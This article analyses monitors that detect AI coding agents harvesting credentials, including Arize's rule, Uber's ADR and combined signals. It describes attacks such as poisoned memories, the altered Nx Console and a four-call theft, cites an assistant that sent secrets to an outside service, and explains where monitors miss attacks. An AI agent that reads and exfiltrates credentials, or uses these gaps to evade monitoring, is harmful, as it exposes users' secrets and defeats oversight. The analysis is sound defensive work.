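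In the harmless sessions, agents recalled things like deadlines and contact details, then emailed a status update to the user's team. The detector flagged 41.2% of these 4,160 sessions, which came from 13 models. It couldn't have done much better, because the harmful and harmless sessions contained the same operations and differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector was designed not to use.

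An earlier version of the work measured the false-positive rate on sessions that contained poisoned memories but leaked nothing. Those sessions weren't ordinary work, and the problem became clear only when the researchers tested sessions that were.

ChainWatch's rule R3, which matches a read followed by a network call that carries the data, could have the same weakness. An agent that reads a customer record and emails it to a colleague fits the pattern, so R3 would block the email. To avoid this, the rule would also have to check whether the recipient makes sense.

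### Reads outside the project folder

In May 2026, attackers published an altered version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code. It was available for 18 minutes, ran on roughly 6,000 machines, and stole credentials for SSH, GitHub, Amazon and the package registry npm. Arize, which sells software for recording and monitoring what agents do, then looked for a simpler sign of harvesting. It asked whether a call that harvests credentials would look different from an ordinary one in its records of agent sessions.

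Arize concluded that a monitor would be able to distinguish a harvest from ordinary work. An ordinary session reads files inside the project, while a harvesting session opens files in the user's home folder, such as `.aws/credentials`. Arize therefore wrote a rule that counts file reads outside the project folder and raises an alarm if there are any.

The company tested the rule on ten synthetic normal sessions, each with three or four reads inside a demonstration project, and one simulated harvest. In the harvest, the simulated attacker first read an ordinary project file as cover, then seven files outside the project, including an SSH private key. The rule counted all seven despite the harmless first read.

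The demonstration shows that the counter works, but it couldn't have produced a false alarm, because Arize wrote the normal sessions to stay inside the project folder and the attack to leave it. Arize discloses that the data is synthetic. A buyer needs to know how often real agents leave the folder for good reasons, which the demonstration doesn't measure. Agents sometimes read installed libraries or cached files elsewhere on the machine, and Arize recommends making exceptions for these.

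The alarm also adds up the reads from all sessions over the previous 24 hours. If a company ran 10,000 sessions a day and one ordinary session in 1,000 opened a single file outside its project, the alarm would always be on. A more useful alarm would evaluate each session separately and give credential files more weight than other files.

The rule misses secrets inside the project. NordLayer's assistant took most of its secrets from a project file, so the rule probably wouldn't have counted those reads. Printing the environment variables doesn't involve a file path, so it wouldn't count either. In the four-call theft, only the read of the SSH configuration would set off the alarm.

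It would also have missed the attack that inspired it. The altered Nx Console ran its own code instead of using the agent's tools, so its reads wouldn't have appeared in the agent's records. Arize acknowledges this and recommends honeytokens to cover such cases.

### When the monitor knows what the user asked for

A file's location only roughly indicates whether the task requires the file. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a monitor at Uber that tries to judge this directly. Software on employees' computers reads logs from Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and reconstructs each session from the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads SSH keys and then makes a web request, the mismatch is visible in the record.

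A language model screens each session and passes anything doubtful to a stronger model, which can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies before it decides.

The researchers tested ADR and three other detectors on 302 tasks, which involved an average of 28.5 tool calls each:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 260) |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
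| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ADR's lack of false alarms is promising, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would still handle 260 of them without a false alarm about 7% of the time. The researchers also drew on Uber's experience to build the test, which probably favoured their system. On AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, ADR caught all 38 attacks but flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks. ALRPHFS flagged the same number of harmless tasks and caught 32 attacks.

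ADR's results suggest that context helps. When the researchers took away the stronger model's access to the source code, for example, the share of attacks it caught fell from 67% to 57%. But they didn't report a test without the user's request, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing that request.

ADR's daily use at Uber, where it processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, gives better evidence about false alarms. Of the alerts that went to human analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but not malicious (mostly authorised security testing), and 49% were false. Many of the false alarms came from complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase.

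Half the alerts in the queue were genuine, but these were most often credential exposures, and the hundreds of serious ones that Uber describes were accidental. The same rate would be remarkable for thefts. Uber's analysts would probably have counted NordLayer's assistant as a real problem too, and its owner did need to replace those passwords. Exposures are common enough for a monitor to find regularly. Sessions in which someone is stealing credentials are rare and harder to find, and the 34% is little evidence of how well a monitor can find them.

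Uber had much better precision with a simpler check. Before a prompt goes to the agent, a filter searches it for text that looks like a credential and can block the prompt. In hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 unique credentials, of which 206 were real. Li and colleagues at Uber say that such checks work for secrets with recognisable patterns but not for attacks that require an understanding of context. A theft monitor needs that context because it has to judge why the agent accessed a secret.

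### Ten thefts in 100,000 sessions

Uber's agents run about 100,000 sessions in ten days. Suppose that ten of these were harvests and that a monitor caught 95% of them. (Nobody has published the true number for any company, so ten is only an illustration.) The monitor's precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

where p is the share of sessions that are harvests, r is the share of harvests that the monitor catches, and f is its false-positive rate. With p = 0.0001 and r = 0.95, the results are:

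| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1%, the rate for Zavrak's best detector | about 7,100 | 0.13% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 49% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the security team would review about 100 false alarms a day to find one theft. After a few weeks of that, people are likely to start closing alerts without reading them. At 0.01%, the team would get roughly one false alarm and one real one a day, which is manageable.

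No detector in Zavrak's or Uber's tests has demonstrated a false-alarm rate that low. Zavrak's best detector would have to produce about 700 times fewer false alarms. ADR might be much closer, but it was tested on only 260 harmless tasks, which is far too few to tell. To be reasonably confident that a monitor's rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. A company of Uber's size has that many sessions in three days, so it could measure false alarms on its own traffic. Measuring how many thefts the monitor misses is harder, because nobody knows about the missed ones.

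A monitor can achieve a very low false-alarm rate by requiring two signs before raising an alarm. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01%. Together they will catch fewer attacks, about 90% instead of 95%, but about 47% of alarms will be real attacks.

Legitimate sessions that look like harvesting tend to fail several checks at once. NordLayer's assistant, for example, read a sensitive file, read more of it than it needed, and sent the contents outside the company. If one in five of the sessions that the first check wrongly flags also fails the second, the combined false-positive rate is 0.2%, which means about 200 false alarms and a precision of only 4%. A second check helps much more if it wrongly flags different sessions from the first.

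### Signs that work together

Four signs seem worth combining: whether the type of file fits the task, how many secrets the agent reads, how fast it works, and where the data goes. The table applies three of them to an imagined legitimate session, NordLayer's assistant, and the four-call theft.

| Sign | Agent fixing a database error | NordLayer's assistant | Four-call theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type and task | A `.env` file, which fits | A settings file that the project's instructions named | SSH configuration, with no task that needs it |
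| Breadth | One variable | A whole file, later every variable | Every variable |
| Next destination | The application's own database | An external AI service | An unfamiliar webhook |

The file type alone can be enough reason to block an agent from reading a private key. Deciding whether to block a read of a `.env` file also requires information about the task, so the monitor needs the host's log or something like ADR's sensor.

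How much an agent reads distinguishes the thief from the agent fixing the database, but not from NordLayer's assistant. A company can make this a better sign by giving its own agents a tool that returns one named value. Agents doing ordinary work will then have less need to read everything, and a full listing of the environment will stand out more.

Speed is the weakest sign. It may distinguish an agent from a person, but coding agents doing ordinary work also make many calls quickly, and neither Zavrak nor Uber's researchers report testing speed on its own. Speed could be more useful to a credential's issuer, which may be able to see a key used from a new address minutes after an agent read it.

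The destination of the data is the best-supported signal, mainly because of the memory study, where the address was the only difference between harmful and harmless sessions. A case described by Elastic also supports it. A developer's Mac with Claude Code installed had been producing alerts since 20 July 2026, many of them noise connected with AI tools. One of Elastic's searches started from the bad reputation of a domain contacted by a program launched under the agent. Another started from related alerts about behaviour on the machine, including one for an AI tool installing software that would keep running. Together, these searches showed a single sequence in which something had sent out credentials and then set itself up to start again later.

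A reputation check can't flag an address that nobody has reported yet, and a familiar address isn't always safe. In 2025, the Nx attackers uploaded stolen secrets to GitHub, which developers' machines routinely contact. A monitor also has to make an exception for the company's model provider, because an agent that uses a remote model sends the provider almost everything it reads.

The most promising sign that an agent is harvesting environment variables is a broad read followed by a call that sends the secrets to an address the task doesn't require. Alerting on either step alone would flag a lot of legitimate work. A proxy could log the read without raising an alarm, then block the call if the task doesn't require its destination.

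This combination of signals doesn't work against an attacker who types the requests and reads the replies, as METR's attacker did. The file appears to fit the task because the attacker wrote the task, and no outgoing call follows because the attacker gets the secrets from the replies. The only signal left is how widely the agent reads, which can't identify a harvest by itself, since NordLayer's assistant read just as much with no attacker present.
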